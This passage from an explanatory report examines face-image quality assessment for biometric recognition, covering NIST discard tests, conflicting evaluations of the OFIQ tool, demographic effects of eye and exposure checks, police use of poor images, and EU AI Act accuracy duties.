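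NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* applies this test to border pictures. NIST first sets the threshold so that the miss rate for 15 accurate recognition algorithms is 1%. It discards the worst 1% or 5% of webcam pictures taken on arrival when comparing them with visa-style photographs. Pictures from self-service kiosks include more very poor ones, and NIST discards the worst 20% of them when comparing them with the webcam pictures.

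If 100 of 10,000 pictures fail to match, a perfect filter would remove every miss by discarding 1% of the pictures. The table shows the effect of discarding more from the same set. Its numbers are arithmetic, not NIST's results. Any useful filter falls between the two extremes.

| Discarded | Misses left, perfect filter | Good pictures refused, perfect filter | Misses left, random filter | Good pictures refused, random filter |
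|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| 5% | 0 | 400 | 95 | 495 |
| 20% | 0 | 1,900 | 80 | 1,980 |

Even a perfect filter that refuses 5% of travellers turns away four people who would have matched for every one who would not have. NIST also found that quality software is better at identifying the least recognisable pictures than the worst 5%, which is another reason to keep the refused share small.

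Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports that different companies led different categories of NIST's rankings in September 2025. Fraunhofer IGD had the lowest miss rate after the worst 1% of arrival pictures were removed, Daon after the worst 5%, and Pixel Solutions on the kiosk pictures. Software submitted in 2022 and 2023 was still in the top five in several categories, so progress has been slow.

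In July 2026, Busch still described OFIQ as the best performer in this test. This seems to conflict with the September rankings, although he may have used a different summary of the results, such as the average over all discards up to 20%.

Tests outside NIST give mixed evidence on whether OFIQ is useful in practice. Biometric Update's *OFIQ community reviews early results of biometric quality assessment tool* reports that, in a test by eu-LISA and the European Commission's research centre, OFIQ predicted the accuracy of eu-LISA's matching system much better than the vendor's own quality score did. But researchers working for the US Department of Homeland Security tested OFIQ with 16 commercial recognition systems and found its unified score of "extremely limited" use. According to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*, the systems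 were highly accurate even on images with very low scores, and filtering images by quality did not substantially reduce errors.

Busch replied that the dataset's size and the choice of systems made the study less relevant to OFIQ's users, as Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration* reports. Both findings could be right. A strong recognition system may handle pictures that are difficult for OFIQ's MagFace network, and refusing those pictures then has drawbacks but almost no benefit. An operator would have to run the discard test on the system in use.

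The discard test also counts only misses. Cuellar and colleagues found that false matches were most common near normal image quality, so a filter that removes most misses could leave most false matches in place.

### The people whose pictures are refused

For a traveller at a kiosk, a refusal may mean a delay of a few seconds. But ISO/IEC describes systems that assess a photograph only after sending it to a central server, so the person has to come back hours or days later. In some cases, the Homeland Security researchers found that spending extra time on a second picture did not significantly improve quality.

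Wrongly accepting a poor picture also causes problems, especially if the system stores it. A bad passport photograph can cause a failed match at every border crossing until the passport expires, so it makes sense to apply stricter rules to stored pictures than to the probes compared with them.

Refusals can also fall unequally on different groups, and the check for open eyes could be one cause. NIST's draft formula gives a score of 88 when the gap between the eyelids is 4% of the distance from eyes to chin, 50 when it is 2%, and 12 when the eyes are fully closed. A person with naturally narrow eyes can therefore score lower with them wide open than someone else who is squinting. NIST's plan links to a news story about Richard Lee, a New Zealander of Asian descent whose photograph an automated system rejected because it wrongly classified his eyes as closed.

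Exposure checks have a similar problem with skin colour. eu-LISA calls the variation between demographic groups in OFIQ's exposure measures a "known fact", and OFIQ's developers are working on new algorithms for version 2, planned for 2027. NIST's 2023 test would not have revealed the problem, because it scored underexposure detectors on whether they ranked artificially darkened mugshots correctly. A detector can do that well and still give dark skin a worse score at every level of brightness.

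Unequal refusals can also come from poor photographs rather than a faulty check. NIST points out that cameras underexpose darker skin more often, which causes more false non-matches. If a photograph is too dark, accepting it only delays the failure until the border gate, so the remedy is better lighting rather than a lower pass mark. To tell the two causes apart, an operator needs to know how many people in each group the system refuses and how many of those would have matched anyway.

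### Pictures that nobody can take again

The reason to refuse a poor image is that a measured error rate applies only to the conditions of the test. A threshold that gave one false match in 100,000 on border photographs may give a very different rate on dark video stills filmed from above. If the system refuses such stills, the operator knows roughly how often it will be wrong on the images it accepts.

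Investigators can object that these rules assume the person is in front of the camera and can be asked to take off sunglasses, which a detective can't ask of an unknown thief. The standard's stated scope mainly covers pictures of people who consent to the processing of their data or whose capture is "operationally authorized", and NIST prefers to focus on defects that somebody can fix on the spot. The commercial services in OODFace refused up to two in five pairs with covered faces, so they would often give a detective no result.

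This objection is strongest against a pass mark borrowed from passport photography, because a traveller can replace a refused photograph and a detective usually can't. It doesn't show that police should search with every picture. If a face has only about 5 pixels between the eyes, the search may return little more than a selection of lookalikes. Losing such a lead does the investigation little harm, while following it can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

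Police could also use quality software without refusing any images. The software could pick the best frame from a security video, a task the Homeland Security researchers thought OFIQ might help with. It could then report that frame's defects with the search result, so a detective would know that the face was small, turned and partly covered before reading the list of possible matches. No study described here has tested whether such a warning changes what detectives do.

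### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted on 21 May 2024, put part of the argument for known conditions into law. It treats remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face from a surveillance camera, as high-risk. This category excludes systems that only verify that people are who they claim to be. *OFIQ Evaluation Demographic factors* (Gentric, 2024) cites the Act as part of the reason for testing OFIQ across demographic groups.

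Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to cope as far as possible with errors and faults. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, along with any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. For face recognition, those circumstances include small and partly covered faces. The Act sets no minimum distance between the eyes in an image and no maximum error rate, so a provider could comply by clearly describing the weakness, without making the system refuse poor images.

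Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest, so the current text of the law may give a later date.
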